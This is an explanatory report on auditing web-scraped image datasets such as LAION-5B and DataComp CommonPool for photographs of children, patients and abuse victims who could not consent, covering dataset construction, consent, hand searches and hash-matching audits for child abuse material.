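# Auditing web-scale training datasets for images of people who could not consent

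## How photographs of people end up in training datasets

AI models that generate or recognise images learn from very large collections of pictures paired with text. Software builds the largest public collections by gathering pictures and the words beside them from the open web in bulk, and no person looks at the individual entries. The entries include photographs of children, hospital patients, abuse victims and many others who never agreed to appear there. Auditing such a dataset means examining it systematically, by a stated method, to establish whether it holds a certain kind of material and, if possible, how much.

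Most published audits concern two datasets, LAION-5B and DataComp CommonPool (CommonPool). LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-5B in March 2022 with about 5.85 billion image-caption pairs. A group of universities and companies, including LAION members, released CommonPool in spring 2023 with 12.8 billion pairs. A person viewing one image per second without stopping would need about 185 years to view all of LAION-5B and about 400 years for CommonPool.

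### From a blog to a dataset

Suppose an uncle photographs Tom at his sixth birthday party in 2016, and Tom's mother posts the picture on the family blog. The page's code now contains an image tag with the picture's address and, often, alt text. This is a short description for screen readers and search engines, such as "Tom blowing out the candles on his sixth birthday".

Some weeks later a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves them, reaches the blog. It belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived the web since 2008 and publishes a free snapshot about once a month. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts. A site can keep crawlers out with a file named robots.txt, which Common Crawl says it honours. But Common Crawl also says it cannot edit its archive files after publication, so blocking the crawler later mainly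 keeps a page out of future snapshots. In April 2026 a trade body wrote to Common Crawl on behalf of publishers who wanted stored pages removed; CNN, NBC and USA Today were among the 20 that had opted out, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). The Atlantic reported, according to Press Gazette, that New York Times articles were still in the archive after Common Crawl had agreed to remove them. Common Crawl denies misleading anyone. A family blog is unlikely to have more success than these publishers in getting its pages removed.

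To turn the archive into the LAION-5B dataset, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) extracted the image tags from the snapshots' metadata files and kept those with alt text. Roughly 300 small rented computers then downloaded the pictures, each working through 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. The team dropped entries with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, then tested whether the picture and text in each remaining entry matched.

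For that test they used CLIP, a model from OpenAI that converts a picture or a text into an embedding, a list of numbers. Pictures and the texts that fit them get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between a picture's list *u* and a text's list *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

A value of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means that they are unrelated. The team removed English pairs below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26, which reduced about 50 billion images to just under 6 billion. Tom's photograph has a fair chance of passing because his mother described it so well, and the score does not take into account whether he minds.

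To build CommonPool, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, collected about 88 billion pairs of image addresses and texts from all the Common Crawl snapshots between 2014 and November 2022. They tried to download about 40 billion of the images and got 16.8 billion. Filters for sexual and other unsafe content removed about 19%, leaving 13.6 billion. Removing near-copies of images in standard test sets left 13.1 billion, from which the team drew 12.8 billion at random.

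The DataComp team did not test whether captions in CommonPool matched their images, because they built the pool for a filtering contest in which each participant picks a subset and trains a standard model on it. CommonPool can therefore include a family snapshot with a useless caption such as "IMG_2041", though LAION's threshold would probably have excluded it. The team's own best subset, DataComp-1B, has 1.4 billion image-caption pairs.

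### Links instead of pictures

Instead of the photographs, both teams released a link index, a table of links that users download the pictures from. Each row in LAION-5B holds the image's address, caption, width and height, the similarity score, and estimates of how likely the image is to be unsafe for work and how likely it is to carry a watermark.

Datasets are released as lists of links partly for practical reasons. *Theia* (2026) cites copyright and bandwidth as the reasons Incidents1M, another image dataset, was released this way. For LAION, the format is also a legal position. The disclaimer to its cleaned release states that LAION "has never distributed image content itself" (LAION, 2024). That is true, but people mainly use a link index to download the images, and LAION's developers supplied a tool for doing so. They estimate that ten machines can download all of LAION-5B in a week.

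Every download puts a copy on a computer that the curators do not control. When the Stanford Internet Observatory reported abuse images in LAION-5B in December 2023, LAION (2023) took its datasets offline but could not take back the copies. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5,526,641,167 pairs, but it could only urge laboratories still using the old version to switch.

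The same gap weakens the remedy LAION offered individuals. Schuhmann and colleagues advise anyone who finds a sensitive picture to have the website delete it, after which it will be "automatically removed from LAION-5B". Deletion keeps the picture from people who download later, but anyone who already has it keeps it, and the caption, with Tom's name in it, stays in the table unless LAION also deletes the row, which people can request. Deleting the original also leaves copies on other sites. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) traced one document showing a US social security number to a social media account in the individual's own name, but the copy in CommonPool came from a different site. They also describe a person who found their own medical records through LAION-5B and asked for their removal. A LAION author replied that removal was the hosting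 website's responsibility.

Links also stop working over time, and CommonPool is the clearest case because its curators kept only pictures they had downloaded by March 2023. When Hong and colleagues ran the standard download script on a random 12.8 million entries in April 2025, 21.4% failed. For *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) tried 371.8 million DataComp links up to April 2026, and 76.1% still returned a file.

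Estimates of the share of dead links in LAION-5B vary more. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) reported about 10% in its experiments. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, said in Hendrix's *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023) that about 30% of the addresses he checked were offline. He had concentrated on entries likely to be explicit or illegal, which hosts have more reason to remove, so his figure does not describe the whole dataset.

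A photograph may still be online even if its link fails. Hong and colleagues attribute 35.4% of the failures in CommonPool to broken or missing pages and 19.0% to servers that denied access. Some of the pictures in the second group still opened in an ordinary browser, apparently because the server had detected the download script and blocked it. One site that accounts for 0.4% of CommonPool now shows visitors a login screen.

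A working link may also lead to a different picture from the one the curators saw, so CommonPool's table includes a cryptographic hash of each image. The hash is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if even one bit of the file changes. Users can check the hashes to reject substituted images, but the check also rejects the original photograph if the website has resized it.

Two downloads of the same index will therefore rarely match. The results depend on the date, which servers block the script, and the user's settings, such as optional face blurring. This makes research harder to reproduce, and *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes a full reconstruction of LAION-5B as impossible. It also means that an auditor who downloads the dataset in 2025 may not find Tom's picture, because his mother has closed the blog, even though a company that downloaded the dataset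 in 2022 trained on the picture.

The alternative is to store the images centrally, as *Public Domain 12M* (2024) proposes for public-domain pictures. This keeps the dataset stable and spares the original websites from serving the same files repeatedly. It also means that the curator hosts every picture and can delete any of them.

### Training and known uses

In training, a developer feeds the image-caption pairs through a model and adjusts its internal numbers after each batch, so that it gets better at matching captions to pictures or producing pictures from captions. The same photograph usually passes through several times. Gadre and colleagues' largest standard run uses 12.8 billion examples, so a model trained on the 1.4 billion pairs in DataComp-1B would process the photograph of Tom's birthday about nine times.

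The developers of Stable Diffusion, a freely downloadable image generator, trained it on subsets of LAION-5B, and Google used the earlier LAION-400M to train its Imagen model. Hong and colleagues report that Midjourney used LAION's data too. They could not establish whether any commercial model had used CommonPool, because companies seldom disclose their training data. CommonPool's curators say that it overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. The DataComp tables, including the smaller subsets, had 2.2 million recorded downloads, half a million of them in October 2024, but the number of table downloads is a poor guide to how many people have the pictures.

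Both teams advised strongly against using their data in products, but the licence on both tables, CC-BY-4.0, permits commercial use. The licence covers only the tables, because the curators do not own the photographs.

The indexes are still used to build new datasets. Oh and colleagues had an AI model write new captions for about 490 million pictures, to be used in training image generators. About 325 million of the pictures came from DataComp and over 100 million from LAION subsets. A photograph of her son that a mother captioned on a blog in 2016 can therefore get a longer, machine-written caption in 2026.

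### Whose consent

Many people handled Tom's picture before it reached the training dataset. Hong and colleagues distinguish eleven roles between the person in a photograph and the person a finished model makes a decision about. Six of these roles matter most for consent.

| Role | In the example | What this party can agree to, or decides |
|---|---|---|
| Person shown | Tom | Use of his own likeness, once he is old enough |
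| Photographer | His uncle | Copying of the picture, as the likely copyright holder |
| Uploader | His mother | Publication on the blog |
| Site host | The blogging company | Visits by crawlers |
| Curator | LAION, or the CommonPool team | Decides what goes into the dataset and who may have it |
| Model developer | A company or laboratory | Decides what to train and whether to sell it |

One person can hold several of these roles, as when an adult posts a selfie. When different people hold them, one person can't agree on another's behalf just by agreeing to their own part. The uncle may license his picture for anyone to use, but that doesn't settle whether the use respects Tom's privacy. Tom's mother agreed to show the party to relatives, and nobody asked her about any other use.

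The curators relied on site hosts for consent and did not notify anyone. In the questionnaire attached to their paper, Schuhmann and colleagues answer the question about consent by saying they followed each site's robots.txt, "thus users consent to their sites being crawled". They add that the people in a photograph might not have agreed to its upload. Gadre and colleagues also write that people's pictures, including medical images, may be online without their consent.

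For CommonPool, robots.txt is weak evidence even of what site hosts want. The dataset draws on snapshots from 2014 to 2022, and many sites began to restrict AI crawlers only in 2023. Hong and colleagues found that the download script obeys instructions attached to individual images but ignores a site's current robots.txt. Common Crawl's opt-out list (2025) records legal requests from publishers, so it too reflects the wishes of site hosts.

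The University of Washington's human-subjects office told the LAION team that the project needed no ethics review because the researchers did not intervene with the people depicted and the data were public. The CommonPool team cited that answer and held no formal ethics review of its own.

### Who could not consent

People "could not consent" if they lacked the capacity to give valid consent, or if they had the capacity but never received a request for it.

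Young children cannot consent, so a parent decides for them, and the parent may have agreed only to a narrow use of a photograph. Hong and colleagues describe a picture in CommonPool of a child lying unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and illness in the caption. Such pictures often come from news articles or blogs, and the parents may well have agreed to have them published there.

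An adult patient may be unconscious or confused when photographed. Another may be lucid and sign a consent form, but only for use of the photograph in a medical file. Victims of sexual abuse did not consent to the act shown in the picture, and a child could not have given valid consent. The dead cannot be asked, though some made their wishes known and most left relatives.

The largest group is probably people whose picture someone else posted, such as a wedding guest or a former partner. Most are competent adults who could have answered if asked, but they had no part in the upload and so no chance to refuse. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION-5B contained many intimate images whose subjects, most of the time, probably never wanted them distributed.

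People who were not asked for consent and people who could not give it need different remedies. A notice or a working opt-out form would help an adult whom nobody asked, but not a six-year-old, a patient in a coma or a dead person. Someone else must decide for them, or the picture must stay out of the dataset. Incapacity can also end. Tom turns sixteen in 2026 and will soon be able to decide for himself, but nobody can list all the copies of his picture.

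Auditors cannot see any of this directly, and neither table has a column that records consent. They can count people who look like children or patients, and captions or source pages that suggest the same, but they have to infer who agreed to what.

### Why outsiders can audit only open datasets

All audits of this kind need the dataset's list of entries. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs, and Google trained a model named BASIC on 6.6 billion, more than LAION-5B contains. Neither company released the data. An outsider can query such a model and sometimes get it to reproduce a training example, which proves that the example was in the dataset. But this method can't establish how many such examples there are or that a particular one is absent. Schuhmann and colleagues gave this as a main reason for publishing LAION-5B, arguing that closed data make proper outside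 investigation "very hard or even impossible".

Thiel, whose findings led to the withdrawal of LAION-5B, agreed. He told Hendrix that he could do the analysis only because the data were open, and that he suspected other generative models had the same problem to varying degrees. Almost all the published faults are therefore in datasets whose makers let others inspect them, and the lack of published faults in closed datasets is not evidence that they are cleaner.

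Audits of open datasets have limits too. Re-LAION-5B is available only to applicants who state their affiliation and accept conditions of use. In most countries, researchers may not search for abuse images by looking at them. Hong and colleagues downloaded only a thousandth of CommonPool because they lacked storage space. They also concede that audits like theirs may give developers another reason to keep training data secret, although they think the move toward secrecy was already well under way.

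## Audits that search by hand for identifiable people

In a hand search, someone looks through part of a dataset for photographs of real people, then tries to find out who they are, where the pictures came from and whether anyone agreed to their use. Captions and web addresses often contain part of the answer, and a reverse image search, which finds images similar to a given picture, can supply more. Journalists and researchers were already searching this way before LAION-5B existed.

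### Flickr albums, ImageNet and LAION-400M

In 2005 a mother in Evanston, Illinois, joined the photo-sharing site Flickr, uploaded pictures of her children, Chloe and Jasper Papa, and then mostly forgot about the account. In 2019 the New York Times reported that their faces were in MegaFace, a dataset for testing and training face recognition (IGPA, *How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology*).

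Researchers at the University of Washington built MegaFace in 2015 from Flickr pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse a picture on stated conditions. In *MegaFace*, Harvey (2021) counted 3,311,471 photographs from 48,383 Flickr accounts and found that 69% of the licences prohibited commercial use. Companies and government agencies had nevertheless downloaded the dataset thousands of times. Harvey could check every licence because Flickr stores it with the photograph. The files don't record whether Chloe and Jasper agreed to anything, so someone has to find the family to learn that.

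In *Large Datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) report finding pictures of children in Open Images, a dataset built from Flickr. They contacted an uploader and confirmed through Flickr that there had been no consent, but they do not say how many such pictures they found. They also object to curators who treat a Creative Commons licence as consent from the people shown.

Their main audit concerned ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures behind much of the progress in image recognition after 2012. Face detection software found between about 101,000 and 132,000 people in the standard version, depending on the program. The researchers then used automatic scores for nudity, age and gender to choose categories to check by hand, such as "bikini" and "miniskirt". They found 62 images that they classed as misogynistic, including pictures taken up women's skirts and secret photographs of women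 on beaches. An auditor can tell from how such pictures were taken that the women did not consent. Prabhu and Birhane could identify some of the women by name using a reverse image search engine, including teachers and medical professionals. They withheld further details to avoid drawing attention to the women.

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, searched LAION-400M, the predecessor of LAION-5B, through its public search page. Typing "aunty" or "mummy" returned pornography, and other harmless words returned scenes of rape. To check whether the search tool was skewing the results, they downloaded the captions and web addresses of all 413.9 million entries and counted words. Of the 34,516 entries with "desi", a word for South Asian people and things, 34.1% also contained a term from a short list that included "porn", "sex" and "hot". The figure for "Latina" was 28.2%.

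LAION's automatic label marked only 164 of the 11,782 suspect "desi" entries as unsafe. Birhane and colleagues take this as a sign that the label was unreliable, but it could also mean that their word list was too broad. If the filter matched parts of words, "hot" would catch every "photo" and "hotel". Only opening the pictures can settle this. The researchers describe nausea and headaches from that work, and they did it away from their offices so that coworkers would not see the screen.

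### A patient who found her own photographs

In September 2022, a California artist who goes by Lapine used the website Have I Been Trained, which lets people check whether their work is in LAION-5B. She uploaded a recent photograph of her face. The site returned two before-and-after pictures that her surgeon had taken in 2013, during treatment related to a rare genetic condition, dyskeratosis congenita. She had signed a form that authorised only her doctor's private use of them.

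Ars Technica's *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set* (2022) confirmed Lapine's find from records and photographs she supplied. It is not known how the pictures reached the web. Her surgeon died in 2018, and Lapine suspects that someone took the pictures from his files after his death.

Because the signed form specifies the permitted use, this is the best-documented breach of consent in any of these audits. No name accompanied the pictures, so an outsider would have struggled to find the case, but Lapine recognised her own face.

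The missing name made it harder for Lapine to have the image removed. LAION had a form for removal requests under European data protection law, but The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample* reports that it processed these requests only if identifying data, such as a name or address, accompanied the image. Ars Technica pointed out that face search services can identify people in photographs that have no caption. On LAION's chat server, an engineer referred a friend of Lapine's to the hosting website and suggested compiling a list of unwanted web addresses that developers could choose to block.

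While looking for Lapine's pictures, Ars Technica found thousands of similar patient photographs in the dataset. It said only that their status might be questionable. The evidence supports no stronger claim, because some of those patients may have agreed to publication, for example in a medical journal, and nobody has checked each picture against a consent form.

Searching for oneself also depends on a recent picture resembling the old one. An adult can reasonably try it, but Tom, who is now sixteen, might upload a selfie and get no match with the birthday party photo taken when he was six.

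### Children from Brazil and Australia

Hye Jung Han, who researches children's rights and technology at the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch, carried out the best-known hand search of LAION-5B. At least 85 girls in Brazil had reported that classmates used AI to turn pictures from their social media profiles into sexual images. Han turned to the training data because she wanted to know why the fakes looked so realistic, according to Roytburg (2024), in *AI models illegally training on real children, including for explicit materials*.

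Han examined the pictures in a small part of the dataset, along with their captions, web addresses and embedded metadata. In June 2024 Human Rights Watch reported finding 170 photographs of children from at least ten Brazilian states. In one, a two-year-old girl touches her newborn sister's fingers. The caption and metadata contain both girls' names and the exact location of the hospital where the baby was born. Other pictures show births, children dancing in their underwear at home, and teenagers at a school carnival. According to Roytburg, the oldest photographs date from 1994, and many came from parents' blogs or from family videos with few views.

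A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* reported another 190 photographs of children, from every state and territory. One shows two boys, aged three and four, holding paintbrushes in front of a mural. The caption gives their full names, their ages and the name of their preschool in Perth, and Han could not find this information anywhere else on the internet. Captions also identified some children as members of First Nations peoples, such as the Warlpiri and the Tiwi. Many of these peoples restrict the reproduction of photographs of the dead during mourning, so a family may later have reason to withdraw a picture it was once happy to share.

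Schools and photographers hired by families, as well as parents, had posted these pictures. Some pictures no longer appeared on the public versions of the websites they came from, and many did not seem to show up in ordinary web searches.

One picture came from a YouTube video of teenagers celebrating the end of their exams. The uploader had set the video to "unlisted", which keeps it out of YouTube's search results but lets anyone with the link watch it. YouTube told Ars Technica that unauthorised scraping violates its terms of service (*AI trains on kids' photos even when parents use strict privacy settings*, 2024).

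LAION rejected the suggestion that any of this material was private. It told Information Age that everything Human Rights Watch had found was publicly available, and that the organisation "would like to pretend it is not the case". LAION means that a crawler could reach the pictures without a password, which must be true because they are in the dataset, whereas Human Rights Watch means that hardly anyone could have found them. An uploader who chooses "unlisted" expects viewers to come through a shared link, and bulk copying defeats that expectation even though it bypasses no password. The evidence for such an expectation is weaker for pictures that merely failed to turn up in a web search, because a search engine may omit a page for reasons unrelated to the family's wishes.

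### LAION's reply and three different totals

LAION confirmed on 1 June 2024 that the dataset contained the photographs and promised to remove them, but disputed that models trained on it could reproduce personal data verbatim. In its record of the clean-up, published that August, LAION wrote that Han had reported 399 links, that only some of them led to private information about children, and that "many others" did not. It still removed every entry that matched her list, "in abundance of caution".

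Human Rights Watch later confirmed the removal in a September 2024 note, *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse*. The 720 in the title is the number of children in the pictures, which differs from the number of photographs and the number of links.

| Total | What it counts | Breakdown | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | Photographs | 170 Brazilian, 190 Australian | Human Rights Watch |
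| 399 | Links reported to LAION | 41 in a first batch, 358 in a second | LAION |
| 720 | Children shown | 358 Brazilian, 362 Australian | Human Rights Watch |

An average of two children per photograph is normal for pictures of siblings and school groups. The 39 extra links may be additional addresses for the same photographs, or they may lead to pictures that Han reported but left out of the published totals. Neither organisation explains them. LAION's two batches can't simply be the Brazilian and Australian sets, since both sets are larger than 41. The number 358 appears twice in the table, probably by coincidence.

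Human Rights Watch and LAION also disagree over how many links were private because they counted different things. Human Rights Watch counted identifiable photographs of children and said that "some" had names in the caption or web address, while LAION counted links with sensitive information. Both can be correct, but neither has published how many of the 360 photographs came with a child's name, which would settle the disagreement.

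LAION also said that the most effective protection was to take children's pictures off the public internet, and that "parents should behave responsibly" by not posting private information. It argued that other collectors would otherwise gather the same pictures for datasets that outsiders could not inspect. Han told Ars Technica that this advice was unrealistic and "frankly, outrageous", and that the law should protect the pictures instead. She had asked LAION to keep children's data out of future datasets and to remove it regularly from the existing one, but said in June 2024 that it had committed to neither.

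Events in Australia have since given some support to LAION's point about other collectors. In July 2026 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, urged schools to review how they share images. It had received over 100 reports in three months about anonymous accounts that targeted schools and their staff with pictures taken from official school pages, according to Human Rights Watch's *Australia School Photos Scraped for AI-Fueled Image Misuse* (2026). People who misuse these pictures can take them directly from a school's page, so cleaning a training dataset would not stop them.

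But it is unrealistic advice for parents, who cannot delete photos that a school or photographer has posted and may not know the photos are online. The person who posted the exam video had taken a precaution, but the picture still ended up in LAION-5B.

### Why the finds cannot be scaled up

Human Rights Watch says that Han reviewed less than 0.0001% of the dataset. That is one entry in a million, so the review covered fewer than

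5,850,000,000 × 0.000001 = 5,850 entries.

ABC News (2024) reported that the sample contained 5,850 images of subjects ranging from potatoes to planets. At one image per second, a person could look at them all in under two hours. Han told the broadcaster that children seemed over-represented in the sample. She described it to Ars Technica as "a random sample" of about 5,000, while LAION called it "handpicked".

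The arithmetic supports LAION here. If the 5,850 entries were a random sample, each photograph in it would represent a million in the full dataset, and the 190 photographs of Australian children would imply about 190 million. Australia has roughly six million children, so that would be more than thirty pictures per child, all good enough to identify the child or the place. It is much more likely that Han searched in a way that favoured such pictures, perhaps by looking up place names in captions or by moving from one find to similar pictures nearby. The two 2024 reports do not explain how Han chose the entries, so nobody can correct for the selection.

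The sample was large enough, though LAION also objected that it was tiny. If the 5,850 entries had been chosen at random, the 190 hits would put the true share between about 2.8% and 3.7%, which is precise enough for most purposes. The problem is how the entries were selected, which a larger sample chosen the same way would not fix.

Human Rights Watch called its totals a likely "significant undercount". That is reasonable if it means only that more such pictures remain among the billions of entries Han did not open. Even in the entries she opened, she could recognise a child as Brazilian or Australian only if the picture or the text beside it gave some clue. A hand search therefore gives a minimum count and does not show how much higher the true number is.

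In *Neglected Risks*, Caetano, dos Santos and colleagues (2025) selected by hand 1,364 images of identifiable children from #PraCegoVer, a dataset of 272,245 pictures with Portuguese captions. They wanted varied examples for testing detection software and did not need to find every child, so the 0.5% of images they selected is not an estimate of how common children are in the dataset.

A minimum count of such pictures is enough to answer some questions. LAION had relied on automatic filters, but its engineers had to accept that these let such pictures through once Han showed them the photograph of the two boys in Perth, with their names and preschool in the caption. One photograph would have established this as firmly as 360. But a regulator who wants to know how many families to notify, or a developer deciding whether to discard a dataset, needs to know what share of the dataset such pictures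 make up, which requires a random sample of its entries.

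## Audits that match images against lists of known abuse material

Possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a crime in most countries, so auditors cannot lawfully look for it by hand or by random sampling if someone then has to open the pictures. Instead, they use software to compute a short code from each picture and compare it with codes for images that child-protection organisations have already reviewed. This lets them count illegal images without seeing any, but the count is mostly limited to images that somebody had reported before the audit began.

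### What the law lets auditors do

Most American institutions are not allowed to view CSAM, even to verify a finding, and this restriction applied to the Stanford team that audited LAION-5B, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023). David Thiel, who led the audit, told Hendrix that researchers are not allowed to search for such material and must report any they come across. He thought this was why earlier suspicions about the dataset had stayed anecdotal.

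Thiel said nobody was quite sure how the law applied to someone holding a thousand illegal images in a collection of almost six billion, because it usually deals with more deliberate conduct. It is also unclear whether a table of links to illegal images is itself illegal.

Federal law requires American online companies to tell the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the clearing house for such reports, when they become aware of suspected CSAM on their systems. The law does not require them to look for it or specify what a report must contain. Scanning training data may therefore create a duty to report that a developer would not otherwise have. Marcus Rogers, who works on cybersecurity at Purdue University, told 404 Media that "companies just don't want to know".

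A few organisations are allowed to view the images. Canadian law makes exceptions for research, so some American academics send material to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity, for checking. The Internet Watch Foundation, its British counterpart, views and stores images under an agreement with the Crown Prosecution Service. Rogers and a colleague at Purdue have law enforcement status and work in a secure police facility.

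Britain has since changed its law for people who test AI models. Testers who prompted a model to see whether it would produce abuse images risked committing an offence if it did, as the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) explains. In November 2025 the government proposed a "technology testing defence", which the minister Hanson (2025) set out in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*. The plan lets ministers designate AI developers and charities as authorised testers, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The bill containing these amendments became law on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* page. The Act also makes it an offence to deal in AI models optimised to create CSAM, which was previously legal according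 to the UK government's (2026) factsheet.

It is unclear whether the new permission will help dataset auditors. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes it as a way to test whether models can generate abuse images, whereas an auditor of a training dataset has to examine existing, real photographs. In the United States, the 2026 changes concerned how companies report suspected CSAM. They followed a Senate inquiry into eight companies. One was Amazon, whose reports came from a scan of its training data.

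### Exact and perceptual hashes

Auditors use two kinds of hash, a code that software computes from a picture. One kind, the cryptographic hash, identifies an exact file, so a resized copy does not match. CommonPool's table contains hashes of this kind. Two different files almost never have the same cryptographic hash by accident, so a match makes it close to certain that the file is the listed one.

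A perceptual hash describes roughly how a picture looks. In a simple version, the software shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares and writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each of the others. The result is a string of 64 bits. To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions at which their strings differ:

*d*(*a*, *b*) = number of positions *i* where *a*ᵢ ≠ *b*ᵢ

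It declares a match if *d* is no larger than a tolerance *t* set by whoever runs the tool. A resized copy might differ from the original in one or two positions, while an unrelated picture would typically differ in about 32. PhotoDNA, the Microsoft tool that the Stanford team used, computes a more elaborate code but also looks for close resemblance. A larger tolerance finds more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures that happen to have a similar pattern of light and dark.

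Both kinds of matching depend on a list. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts look at an image at least three times before they add its hash to the list for companies. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing over 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. Matching works as well as it does because the same pictures circulate for years. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in reports to NCMEC over two decades.

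A new picture is not on any list until someone reports it and an analyst reviews it. These lists also do not cover the other people in this report, such as Tom at his birthday party or the patient who found her surgeon's photographs of her in LAION-5B. NCMEC's Take It Down service is the closest thing to a list that people can join themselves. Anyone with an explicit picture of themselves from before they turned 18 can have its hash sent to participating online platforms. In 2025 the service received more than 130,000 requests covering 273,000 images and videos. Platforms use the list voluntarily, and it was designed for them, with no special provision for people who build datasets.

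### Thiel's audit of LAION-5B

The Stanford audit began in September 2023, after an outside researcher reported a suspicious entry and could not get anyone to act on it. The first sample produced no matches. But the team already used PhotoDNA to screen the social media posts it studied, and *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) based its search of the dataset on the same tool.

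The team sent image addresses to Microsoft's service, which fetched each picture and compared it with its list, so no picture passed through Stanford's computers. By default the service accepted five requests per second. At that speed all of LAION-5B would have taken

5,850,000,000 ÷ 5 = 1,170,000,000 seconds,

or about 37 years. Thiel therefore started with the entries he judged most likely to be illegal. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) puts the number of entries the study covered at more than 32 million, about 0.5% of the dataset.

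Stanford sent the URLs of matching images to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which could legally view the images. The centre classified each image as a type of abuse image, a false match, or a picture of a person whose age was unclear.

The team then used the confirmed matches as starting points for a wider search. LAION-5B comes with an embedding for each picture, and pictures with similar subjects have similar embeddings. For each confirmed image, the team retrieved the entries with the closest embeddings and sent those to PhotoDNA as well. In one part of the dataset, 27 matches led to 2,773 further unconfirmed candidates, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. Thiel told Hendrix that the Canadian check had to come first because an unrelated picture among the starting points, such as one of a toaster, would have spoiled the wider search.

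Because PhotoDNA could find only listed images, the team ran a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, on the candidates PhotoDNA did not recognise. The classifier estimates how likely a picture is to be CSAM, even if nobody has seen it before. The team sent the highest-scoring candidates to the Canadian centre for checking. Finally, NCMEC gave Stanford access to a database of cryptographic hashes, which the team compared with hashes in the dataset's own records. This could identify a picture even after it had disappeared from the web, but only if the file was an exact copy of one in the database.

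The audit found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them. The other 2,218 were not all false alarms. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the Canadian centre confirmed matches "where possible", and the person's age was unclear in some pictures. The Register reports that some of the 1,008 images appear in the dataset more than once. Thiel considered repetition harmful in itself, because a model trained repeatedly on images of the same victim is more likely to generate images of someone who resembles her.

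In the paper, Thiel wrote that having LAION-5B's pictures in late 2023 "implies the possession of thousands of illegal images". The validated count was about one thousand. "Thousands" is justified only if a large share of the unvalidated entries were also illegal, or if the audit missed many illegal images.

Thiel had reasons to think his count of 1,008 was too low. The industry's lists are incomplete, and the label he used to find likely entries was unreliable. He also had no access to the pictures LAION had originally downloaded, and about 30% of the links he checked were dead. He told Hendrix that the true number was therefore probably at least 30% higher. If dead links had led to abuse images as often as live ones, the increase would be 43% (1,008 ÷ 0.7 = 1,440). Dead links probably led to them more often, since hosts have good reason to delete such pictures.

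### LAION's count and its "upper bound"

After withdrawing the dataset, LAION ran its own matching before releasing the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. In early 2023, it had computed cryptographic hashes of the dataset's images to prevent anyone from substituting other images. In 2024, it compared those hashes with lists of known abuse material from three sources. The comparison didn't require opening any links, so it also covered images that had gone offline since they were hashed.

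| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All three, counting each entry once | | 2,236 |

The three counts add up to 2,861, more than the total of 2,236 links, so they overlap. The two charities' lists hold 16.2 million hashes between them, the figure LAION gives for the size of its search. LAION called 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links to potential CSAM known to these organisations. It said the true number was probably much lower because many of the links would be dead, and that its result refuted claims that there were many thousands.

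The table gives good reason to doubt this. Even if no entry appeared on both charities' lists, together they account for at most 1,129 + 18 = 1,147 matches. At least 2,236 − 1,147 = 1,089 entries, nearly half of the total, were found only because Thiel had supplied their hashes. Before he did so, the same reasoning would have given an "upper bound" of 1,147, which would have been too low by about half if his matches were sound. The number of hashes on a list also doesn't reliably predict how many matches it will produce. The Internet Watch Foundation's list produced about 8 matches per million hashes and the Canadian one about 81.

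LAION's matching had a second gap because it used only exact hashes. It missed any copy of a listed image that a website had resized or saved again, which websites do routinely. Thiel's search had started from perceptual matches, which may be why his short list added so many entries. The figure of 2,236 is therefore an upper limit only on exact copies of the listed files, not on all copies of pictures the charities already knew about.

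LAION also subtracted Thiel's 1,008 from the 2,236 matched links and inferred that the other 1,228 or so were probably dead. But Thiel's 1,008 included only entries that outsiders had validated, so a live entry could have been left out because nobody had been able to determine the person's age.

Thiel's own estimate is no better supported. He told Hendrix his "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what his team had found, but he did not show how he arrived at that. The range depends on what he meant by "found". If he meant the 1,008 validated entries, it is about 2,000 to 5,000, which includes LAION's figure. If he meant the 3,226 suspected entries, it is about 6,500 to 16,000, and neither audit has evidence for that many. LAION is right, though, that nobody can simply scale up the Stanford count. Thiel searched where he expected to find abuse images, so the other 99.5%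 of the dataset should contain proportionally far fewer.

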